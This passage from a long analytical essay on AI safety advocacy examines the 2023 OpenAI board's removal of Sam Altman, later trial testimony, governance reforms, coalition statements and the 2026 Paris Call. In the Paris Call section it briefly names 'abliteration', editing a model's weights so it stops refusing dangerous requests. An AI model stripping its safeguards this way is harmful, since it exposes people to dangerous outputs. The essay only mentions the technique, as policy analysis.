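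In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process by the board". The directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples.

By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could hire OpenAI's staff, according to California Insider. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He could imagine her being right in extreme circumstances, but he was sure the board wasn't facing them.

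Murati, who had supplied the evidence for the memo, pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman in different roles. The board replaced her with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the founder of the streaming site Twitch. By Monday evening more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter saying they would quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Nadella had promised to hire Altman and said anyone else from OpenAI would be welcome at Microsoft. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. He testified in 2026 that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

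On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats as part of the settlement, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined. Microsoft received a non-voting seat (Laird, 2023, *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*).

### WilmerHale's review and Musk's trial

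In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI released a summary of the findings but no full report.

WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the board had acted "within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

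The directors who commissioned this review had taken office through the same settlement that brought Altman back, and Laird thought a new board was almost certainly a condition of his return. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but he said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Fortune (2024) pointed out in March that OpenAI still hadn't explained what had caused the loss of trust. The summary contains findings that were awkward for each side, which makes it more believable than a simple exoneration, but outsiders can't compare its conclusions with the evidence.

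Much more came out in Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. Jurors in Oakland heard from Altman, Sutskever and Nadella in the spring of 2026, and watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati. The jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court therefore never decided whether the directors had been right to remove Altman.

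Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Altman was defending his job and reputation. Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers. Even so, he confirmed under oath what he had written about Altman and also criticised how the board handled the removal, so his account doesn't entirely favour either Altman or the board.

### Legal authority

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman. They had four votes out of six, and the bylaws required neither notice nor cause. The law firm WilmerHale agreed that they had acted within their discretion. The directors did not have to consult Microsoft, because its investment gave it no say in the decision.

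"Coup" is therefore the wrong word, although Altman and Brockman reportedly used it at the time and Fortune (2024) used it later. A coup is an unlawful seizure of power, usually by subordinates, and Altman answered to the directors. But legality is only the first of Beetham's three conditions, and the directors lost their position because they failed to satisfy the staff on the other two, shared beliefs and consent.

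### Adequate grounds

A board can replace a chief executive without the kind of proof a criminal court needs. If directors can't believe what the chief executive tells them, they can't oversee the organisation, and that alone is a serious reason to replace him. The directors also knew first-hand what Altman had told them. The episode of the three enhancements is the best example, because Toner could compare Altman's statement with what the committee had approved.

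Toner testified that no single event led to the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and what she called his manipulation of the board's processes. McCauley said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*) and said that others at OpenAI were copying Altman's behaviour. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Altman disputed these portrayals and testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

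Sutskever's memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. He wrote that Altman had been pushed out of the start-up incubator Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from a colleague, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and he didn't check it with Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

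The memo's most serious charge has the same problem. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about sending the model GPT-4 Turbo through an internal safety review. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon, and in 2025 he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was probably right, but his opinion depends on an assumption that Sutskever couldn't confirm.

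Because so much of the memo came from Murati, the agreement of four directors was weaker evidence than it looked. They were much like the five advocates who all take their opinion from one source and can all be wrong together. Murati may have been right, and she repeated her main complaints under oath. Toner and McCauley also had their own experience of Altman. But the directors had good reason to check the memo before acting on it.

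Altman's supporters can point to WilmerHale's finding that his conduct didn't require removal. But the directors didn't need to show that removal was required, because their bylaws let them dismiss a chief executive for any reason or none, and a dismissal can be wise without being required. The finding also doesn't establish that Altman told the truth, since boards sometimes forgive a dishonest executive whom they consider valuable.

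WilmerHale's statement that safety concerns didn't cause the decision is compatible with Toner's story about the GPT-4 approvals if the directors objected to Altman misreporting the approvals and didn't think the products were dangerous. Toner gave a similar account after she left, writing that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Fortune (2023) reported. On the evidence now public, the directors had adequate grounds for distrusting Altman but a weaker case for dismissing him that week without checking further.

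### A fair hearing

The board gave Altman no hearing. The usual reason for hearing the accused is fairness, but a hearing also helps the people judging avoid mistakes. Altman might have had a good explanation for some of the episodes. If he had lied about them at a hearing, the directors' case would have been stronger.

The directors could have questioned other people without immediately alerting Altman, though each conversation would have increased the risk of a leak. The memo suggested talking to two of Sutskever's colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had done so. He hadn't spoken to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo describes, and he couldn't recall the directors discussing whether to interview any of the people it named. The other directors may have made inquiries without his knowledge, but WilmerHale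 concluded that the board had not conducted a full inquiry.

Sutskever said the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He still thinks second-hand information can be useful, but now calls it "an invitation for further investigation". Nothing he learned later changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, though he came to realize how little he knew about it.

Given these admissions, the phrase "deliberative review process" in the board's announcement seems to overstate what the board did. The directors did deliberate, and WilmerHale concluded that the announcement accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. But most readers would assume that a board's review of its chief executive included asking him for his side, and this one did not.

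### Reasons for the people affected

About 750 employees and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned only that Altman had not been consistently candid. Nadella asked the directors for more and testified that their answer "just didn't sort of suffice", given that Microsoft was an investor and close partner. People Matters reports that he attributed the crisis to internal tensions and poor communication. According to Courthouse News, he called the board's handling "amateur city" and thought some "jealousies" might have been involved.

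Nadella wasn't neutral. McCauley testified that he seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, and he was planning to hire OpenAI's staff while asking its board for explanations. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. But the employees had the same complaint, and most of them had no access to the directors.

The board seems not to have prepared for such questions because it didn't expect them. WilmerHale found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and didn't anticipate that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever hadn't expected the staff to "feel strongly either way". This was a serious misjudgement for people who had spent weeks or months thinking about the company's leadership.

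The board had reasons to say little. An executive may sue directors who publicly accuse him of lying. A detailed explanation could also have exposed Murati, and the memo accuses Altman of subtly retaliating against her after she criticised him. But the board could have explained without her screenshots that Altman had misreported safety approvals to it, and that directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) calls the ChatGPT episode a vivid example for jurors, and it would have been just as vivid for the staff in 2023. Toner didn't speak about the events at length until May 2024.

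The one explanation the executives heard may have made matters worse. Toner's remark about destroying the company would be defensible if the board had evidence of danger, because a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity could have a duty to close a subsidiary that endangered people. But the board's complaint was about candour. An executive who heard the remark could reasonably conclude that the directors would accept the loss of everyone's job for reasons they weren't willing to give.

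### Conflicts of interest

The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, so they had no direct financial reason to keep or dismiss Altman. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that conflicts of interest didn't appear to have been an issue, unless the directors had acted mainly to entrench themselves as an "effective altruist" bloc. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly blamed the board's "religion of 'effective altruism'". The vote count counts against this theory, because Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes and needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever, neither of whom had a public role in the movement.

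Toner's position was more awkward. She had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. In October 2023 Toner published an article criticising OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it mainly for praising Anthropic, and he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and, at least at one point, supported removing her. So by November she was judging a chief executive who may have wanted her off the board.

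Altman's attempt to remove Toner from the board gave her a personal interest in the outcome, which she ought to have discussed openly with the other directors. That interest alone didn't require her to abstain, because such a rule would let a chief executive disqualify any critical director by trying to remove them. Without her vote, the other directors who supported removing Altman would also have been one short of a majority.

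Sutskever gave more damaging testimony in his deposition. He said that on the weekend after the dismissal, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which company had approached the other first. He then joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, on which Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner.

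When the transcript became public, Toner replied, "This part is false." The Marketing AI Institute reports that she wrote that she hadn't made the call with Anthropic happen, and disagreed that the other directors had favoured a merger. Neither she nor Sutskever disputes that a call took place. Sutskever's impression of who was enthusiastic is weak evidence, because he was recalling the call almost two years later and was unsure of several details. But Toner also has an obvious reason to reject his account.

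The call came after the vote, so even if Sutskever remembered it correctly, it doesn't show that anyone dismissed Altman in order to merge the companies. Sutskever himself voted for the dismissal but opposed the merger. Still, a board that has just removed its chief executive without explaining why should be very careful about talking to his main competitor. The talks allowed critics to claim that the directors had acted to bring about a merger, and Toner's links to Anthropic's founders made that claim easier to believe.

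Sutskever's conflict was probably worse than Toner's, though it has attracted much less attention. He brought the complaint, assembled the evidence, and cast the deciding vote. He was also a party to some of the disputes. The memo accused Altman of undermining him and of telling him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run, and Wired had reported that he was concerned about his diminished role. He also owned equity in OpenAI, although he testified that he wasn't worried about losing it. A fairer process would have let him give evidence and left the decision to others, but given OpenAI's bylaws and the size of its board, the three independent directors couldn't reach a majority without him.

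### Whether the board needed secrecy

Altman needed to win back only one of the four directors to save his job. If a week's notice had given each of them an independent 15% chance of changing their mind, the chance that at least one did so would have been 1 − 0.85^4, or about 48%. Sutskever did change his mind within three days of the announcement. Altman could also have tried to remove a director first. He, Brockman and Sutskever had half the votes, and Sutskever had recently been open to removing Toner. The people who had given evidence worked for Altman and would have had to face him if the vote failed.

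These are good reasons for keeping the plan secret until the vote. The plan would probably have failed if Altman had found out, but unlike Bankman-Fried's, it had to stay secret only for a short time.

But secrecy also left the directors with almost no allies when they announced their decision. They hadn't tested how the staff would react. They had chosen Murati to lead the company, but she was soon trying to bring Altman back, so they had either failed to secure her support or misjudged it. They had given Nadella no time to prepare Microsoft's customers and no reason to trust the board. Altman and Brockman could then give employees their own account while the board said almost nothing.

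Most of this harm came from what the directors failed to do after the vote, when giving notice could no longer have blocked it. They could have placed Altman on leave instead of dismissing him, kept that decision secret until it took effect, and hired outside lawyers to investigate, which would have given him a hearing. They could also have shown Nadella some of their evidence the same day and told the staff when to expect an answer. This plan would have kept most of the protection secrecy gave them and avoided much of the harm.

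It might have failed too. Altman could have phoned employees while on leave. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. That offer let the staff credibly threaten to leave, however well the directors explained themselves. Some employees also had a financial stake in the company, so their letter wasn't a neutral verdict on the board's conduct.

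The board's formal independence from investors gave it little protection during the five days. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that investors had little say in OpenAI's governance on paper but a lot in practice, because they provided the capital. Microsoft also supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed. A board that can dismiss a chief executive by majority vote still can't make engineers or investors stay. Advocates on such a board therefore have practical as well as moral reasons to explain their decisions.

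### New rules for the board

In March 2024 OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. It also created more board committees, including one on its mission. Three directors with experience of running or advising large organisations were elected to the board, and Altman rejoined it. The hotline should help with one problem from 2023, since an executive in Murati's position could now report concerns without relying on a colleague to pass them on. However, OpenAI's published list of changes includes no right for a chief executive to answer accusations before a vote and no duty on the board to investigate first.

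OpenAI changed the voting rule for dismissing its chief executive when it restructured its business in October 2025. Dismissal previously took a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. According to Schizer's analysis, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), the new bylaws require two-thirds of the for-profit company's directors who aren't employees. On a board made up of Altman and ten outsiders, a simple majority would be six votes, but the new rule requires seven. Four outsiders could then protect a chief executive whom the other six wanted to remove.

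The 2023 vote would have met the new threshold if the same people had sat on the company's board, because all three directors who weren't employees voted for dismissal. Sutskever's vote wouldn't have counted, which is an improvement because he had brought the complaint. Requiring a larger majority also protects against a few directors who share a mistaken view, but it doesn't make them check their evidence, and it makes a justified dismissal harder.

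An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) also set conditions on the restructuring. The nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can effectively approve or reject the company's safety and security decisions about developing and releasing models. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but may not sit on the company's. OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract that sets out the committee's powers and any important changes to it. These written rules give directors who fear that a model is dangerous a way to stop it without dismissing anyone.

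## Cooperation with rivals and respect for other values

OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove Altman, but employees and investors who disagreed with them undid the decision within days. AI safety advocates often depend on people who disagree with them. Three proposed rules are to be considerate to these people, to bargain with them wherever both sides can gain, and not to settle contested values on other people's behalf.

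Someone can keep one of these rules and break another. A lobbyist can be courteous to an opponent while refusing every compromise, and two groups can make a deal that is fair to both but ignores everyone else the law will affect.

### Why large aims call for more consideration

In *Considering considerateness* (2017), Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt argued that people who try to do good together should be much more considerate than ordinary morality requires. According to extracts on the donors' site Giving Compass, they call someone considerate if that person gives notable weight to how others would like to be treated. Being friendly or reliable usually does only a little good directly, but it can do much more indirectly by improving a person's reputation and making others more willing to cooperate. These indirect effects are larger in a community, because each member's conduct affects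 the others' reputations.

*Stefan Schubert on why it’s a bad idea to break the rules* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) discusses the effect of a movement's size. If one member of a ten-person movement exaggerates to win a donation, donors trust all ten people a little less. In a movement of 100, the same exaggeration does ten times as much damage and brings in no more money. If it raises an extra $5,000 but costs each member $100 in future support, the small movement gains $4,000 overall and the large one loses $5,000.

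Whether the damage grows with the size of the group depends on how much outsiders distrust the other members. Someone who catches one member of a group of 100 misbehaving has learned about only 1% of it, so they have less reason to distrust the rest than if the group had ten members. If their distrust shrank in proportion, both groups would lose the same amount overall. But after FTX collapsed, people who had never met Bankman-Fried came under suspicion, which suggests that outsiders don't discount a famous example this way. The argument therefore probably applies most to trustees, funders and anyone else the public sees as representing the group.

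Schubert said readers had mistaken the paper for a plea to be nice, when he meant that people should follow social norms. He thought honesty should usually come before friendliness, so a considerate adviser will sometimes tell people that their project isn't working. He also accepted that breaking a norm is occasionally worth it, and that someone doing very important work needn't write a reference for everyone who asks. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, saw a risk that people might feel entitled to be ruder the more important they think their work is. That risk is especially relevant to people who expect a catastrophe, because few others consider their own work as important.

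Commenters on the paper's summary worried that people could be too considerate. One suggested that if considerate people never bother important people, important people will hear only from the inconsiderate. Another warned that people could use requests for niceness as a weapon. The paper's definition is vulnerable to this because an AI company would like its critics to treat it gently. Schubert's later emphasis on norms is less vulnerable, since ordinary norms allow harsh criticism if it is accurate and fair.

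### A bargain over open models

Many safety advocates object to releasing very capable open models because the developer can't recall a dangerous one or restore safeguards that a user has removed. Supporters of open models reply that research depends on them and that closed models leave a few companies in control.

Suppose a legislature is about to regulate AI, and a safety group and an open-model group both want to shape the law. The law has two parts, and each group puts a value on getting its way on each part.

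| Part of the law | Value to the safety group of strict rules | Value to the open-model group of free release |
|---|---|---|
| The few most capable models | 7 | 3 |
| All other models | 3 | 7 |

If they fight, the winner gets its way on both parts, worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. Each also spends effort worth 1. At even odds, each group can expect

0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

They could instead agree on strict rules for the few most capable models and free release for the rest. Each group then gets 7, because each gives up the part it cares about less. If the safety group has a chance *p* of winning a fight, it prefers the deal when 10*p* − 1 is less than 7, which means *p* is below 80%. The open-model group prefers the deal when *p* is above 20%, so both do better by agreeing when *p* is between those limits.

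Overconfidence can prevent the deal. If each group believes it has an 85% chance of winning, each expects 7.5 from a fight and refuses the deal, though they can't both be right. The deal also fails if both groups care most about the same part of the law. If the open-model group also valued the most capable models at 7, giving them up would leave it with 3, less than it expects from fighting.

Whether an advocate should compromise depends less on her temperament than on how much she thinks partial safety is worth. If she thinks that mid-sized models could also kill everyone, she may value strict rules for only the largest ones at just 2. She then does better by fighting unless her chance of winning is below 30%.

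Each group also has to trust the other. If the safety group stops campaigning, its rival could break the agreement and win everything. If *r* is the chance that the rival keeps its word, the deal is worth 7*r* to the safety group, which beats a fight only when *r* is above 57%. A reputation for keeping promises makes some bargains possible that would otherwise fail, and this may be the best reason to treat opponents considerately.

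In a 2015 article, Toby Ord used the term "moral trade" for exchanges in which each side gains by its own moral standards. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Why altruists should be cooperative* cites the article and argues that even people devoted to preventing extreme suffering, an aim that might seem to excuse almost anything, will prevent more of it by cooperating.

### Whose values count

A bargain between two lobbies can still ignore people who took no part in it, such as women whose harassers make deepfakes with a freely released model. The rule against settling contested values for others protects such people. People disagree about how much freedom, privacy or medical progress to give up to reduce the risk to humanity, and about who should decide. An advocate can easily break the rule without noticing, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and she may feel that she speaks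 for them all.

Müller and Spielkamp call this an illusion of neutrality in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a group concerned with AI's effects on rights and democracy. They object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, because the product outweighs any violation of rights today. They write that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as such methods dominate.

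The objection works against advocates who rely on distant generations, but many don't need to. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Müller and Spielkamp could answer that rights aren't quantities to be traded against deaths, and no calculation can settle that disagreement. An advocate who respects the disagreement can still argue for her own view in public, but she shouldn't write that view into a law or an AI system as though it were a technical detail.

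Müller and Spielkamp also give the two sides a reason to work together. Violations of human rights could erode democracy until countries can no longer coordinate against a larger threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as collapse caused by a misaligned AI, and that people focused on the long term neglect it.

### Researchers on present harms

The conflict with researchers who study bias and surveillance is partly about the word "safety". In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* called "AI safety on whose terms?" Lazar describes it as an argument against a narrowly technical approach in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. He and Nelson wanted more "sociotechnical" work, which studies AI together with the society that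 uses it. They counted threats to human rights, social justice and democracy as safety problems too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky said in an interview for Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and need different names. He also guessed that people working on bias were broadening the term "AI safety" "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Nelson said that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute was the one trying to narrow it.

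Yudkowsky was right that different problems may need different experts. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made a similar point without accusing anyone when he asked people to name the particular risk they meant. But Yudkowsky was only guessing at his opponents' motives, and people accused of sabotage have little reason to bargain. Separate names would be an easy compromise if the two sides weren't also competing for money and official attention.

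Even people who recommend considerateness find it hard to practise. In his interview with Wiblin, Schubert called some professors' articles about AI "really very poor" and said it was outrageous that they wrote so badly on such an important subject. Wiblin said such articles astonished him too, but wondered whether the professors reacted the same way to his own writing.

Lazar also helped organise a workshop to seek common ground between AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the two-day meeting, held in November 2023. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups. But the workshop's participants came from industry and academia, so it included few of the people they were arguing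 about.

The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges that differing priorities have led to conflict, but finds significant overlap in what the two groups want from AI. Shared research is probably the easiest kind of cooperation, because nobody has to give up a priority. Agreeing on what a law should cover first is much harder. Müller and Spielkamp's paper, which discusses events from 2025, shows that the quarrel continued after the workshop.

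### What coalition statements included and gave up

Joint statements show which rivals advocates managed to work with and what they accepted in return. The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have since supported it. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, but left the choice of specific limits for later. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, an organiser, answered critics by pointing to the breadth of its support. He agreed that concrete limits had to come next and said he had just run a workshop to choose among them.

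In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. The heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign the statement, but the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did, along with Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

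This coalition kept its demand strong by leaving out almost everything else, so its members didn't have to agree about bias, jobs or open models in general. People who want a permanent ban conceded that it could end, and people who would let experts decide when to end it conceded that the public must agree too. Requiring public agreement respects the rule on contested values better than a purely technical test would, although the statement didn't explain how to measure public support.

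In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), safety advocates gained allies from many more kinds of organisation by placing their main fear among many others. PauseAI and ControlAI joined, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the declaration has 34 principles, grouped under themes that include concentrated power, human liberty and corporate accountability. The preamble published by the Future of Life Institute raises concerns about privacy, economic prosperity, national security, childhood, family and faith.

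The declaration also takes sides on a contested question when its preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Most people would presumably reject replacement, but altering humans could include much milder ideas that some people sincerely value. Even a coalition that includes unions, churches and both political parties can be dismissive of people outside it.

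### The Paris Call

Several AI companies and supporters of open models signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also signed, as did Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which release some of their models openly. The list also includes Bengio's organisation LawZero and the safety group SaferAI. A later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI.

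On open models, the developers, including open-model companies, acknowledged in writing the risk that safeguards can be removed. The text mentions "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developers agreed that addressing this risk was important, "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development", and safety advocates accepted this recognition of the value of open models. But the text doesn't restrict the release of even the most capable models. In the worked example, the safety group got strict rules for those models in return for its concession, whereas in the Paris clause each side mainly acknowledged the other's concerns.

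The companies gave up little. They promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so a company that gives outside testers little access could argue that it is keeping its promise. The companies also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes copies that other people have downloaded.

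*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked teeth. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. France had stayed out of a September appeal by leaders of more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

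Researchers who study AI's present harms gained least from the Paris Call. It lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks, but doesn't mention bias or discrimination. Advocates who say they want common ground with those researchers could have asked for a sentence about bias and discrimination.

### The costs of cooperation

Working with companies can make advocates less willing to criticise them. Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted in Transformer, suggested that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, observers might think something was going wrong. Ngo gave a small example of this reluctance to criticise when he admitted that he once voted down a post for fear of alienating OpenAI. The Paris Call suggests a partial remedy, since LawZero and SaferAI could support the text while CeSIA attacked it from outside.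 This works only if the groups inside haven't promised to keep quiet and the groups outside don't depend on the same companies for access or money.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would turn AI safety into an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's complaints and neglects the risk of extinction. Proposals that mobilise people, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First replied that Congress will act on AI anyway and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up. A 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation supports McCoy's worry, because extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

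The statements of 2025 and 2026 suggest that a long list of demands makes a message less clear than a wide range of signatories does. Bannon and Rice both signed the superintelligence statement, which made one demand. Lawmakers who receive 34 principles can adopt the easiest ones and say they have responded. McCoy may still be right that unions and churches won't campaign for a demand that ignores their members' worries. If so, advocates have to choose between a clear text and an active coalition.

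A group also gives up more by being considerate to rivals who aren't considerate in return. Leading the Future, a network of political committees financed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million to promote AI. The rules don't require a safety group to refrain from campaigning out of courtesy, and a group that did so would lose. In the bargaining example, a group should refuse a deal with a rival that will probably break it, and it can then fight as hard as it likes. But advocates should still be honest with a hostile company's supporters, because lying to them damages the trust of everyone else who finds out.

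### Rules and penalties

Some groups have written these rules down as advice. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that effective altruists be more helpful, honest, friendly and willing to compromise than usual and, as a penalty, withhold help from people who break these norms. The advice binds nobody, so the rule is *stated*. The advice mainly covers how members of one community treat each other, and covers their treatment of rivals less.

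Social penalties can apply without a written rule. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* lists a worse reputation and, in extreme cases, ostracism or the loss of a job. The Center for AI Safety, for example, parted with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement, when podcast clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" was to walk to the AI companies' labs "and burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want the labs shut down. The center said the connotation of such statements didn't reflect its values.

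The penalty was justified even if Sherman meant no harm, because some listeners could take such words literally. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and harassment. Sherman's penalty shows that the most minimal part of the rule, against appearing to invite violence, has been enforced at least once. There is no known case of an advocate losing a job or a grant for milder breaches, such as insulting researchers who study bias or refusing a reasonable compromise.

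## Recusal, resignation and giving up money

An advocate who is honest, open about her ties and considerate to rivals can still be the wrong person to make a decision if she owes loyalty to someone else or stands to profit from the result. She can stay out of the decision, leave the role or give up her shares. People also resign in protest, which may have nothing to do with a conflict of interest.

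| Act | Example | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A trustee stays out of one vote but keeps her seat | The fairness of that vote | The board loses her knowledge of the matter |
| Leaving over a conflict | She gives up her seat because it clashes with her other job | Her independence in the job she keeps | She loses influence, and her successor may be worse |
| Leaving in protest | She quits because she thinks the institution is doing harm | Her freedom to warn people | She loses inside information and the chance to change decisions |
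| Giving up a financial stake | She sells or forfeits her shares | Her judgement and her credibility | Her own money, or money she would have donated |

Recusal, resignation and giving up money don't substitute for one another. A researcher who quits in protest may keep shares worth millions, and a trustee who owns no shares may still have a conflict of interest because their spouse owns some.

### Recusal at Effective Ventures

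When FTX collapsed in November 2022, two trustees of Effective Ventures had close ties to FTX's charitable arm. Nick Beckstead had run its Future Fund, and William MacAskill had advised the fund. Both recused themselves from FTX matters from then on, so they had no part in deciding how Effective Ventures should deal with its bankrupt donor or investigate its own links to that donor.

But FTX took up much of the boards' time for the next year, so recused trustees could contribute little. This was one reason the membership of the British and American boards changed completely. Other trustees left because of burnout or a misconduct claim, and Rebecca Kagan resigned because she disagreed with how the organisation was handling the aftermath. Recusal also excluded some of the people who knew most about the Future Fund. It works well when a conflict affects one decision in twenty, but a trustee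 whose conflict affects most decisions can do little of the job.

Zachary Robinson had a milder version of the problem. He ran both the American charity and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was preparing to become independent of the charity. He thought different people should ideally hold the two jobs, but a long search found nobody suitable. He kept both, disclosed conflicts to the board and promised to recuse himself where appropriate, for example from decisions about the terms of the separation.

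### Leaving because of a conflict

Holden Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Recusal would hardly have worked, since almost any important decision at OpenAI could affect Anthropic, a direct competitor. By leaving, he gave up a seat that had been a main purpose of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year with his endorsement. Her appointment preserved some of the funder's influence, but also some of the ties that made critics suspicious of the board in 2023.

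Karnofsky's exit ended his duty to OpenAI, but he has disclosed that he has a financial stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic didn't announce the move, which Fortune (2025) reported after he updated his LinkedIn profile. His job now makes it clear that he isn't neutral, so in one respect the conflict is easier to handle than when he helped run a foundation that funded work affecting both companies.

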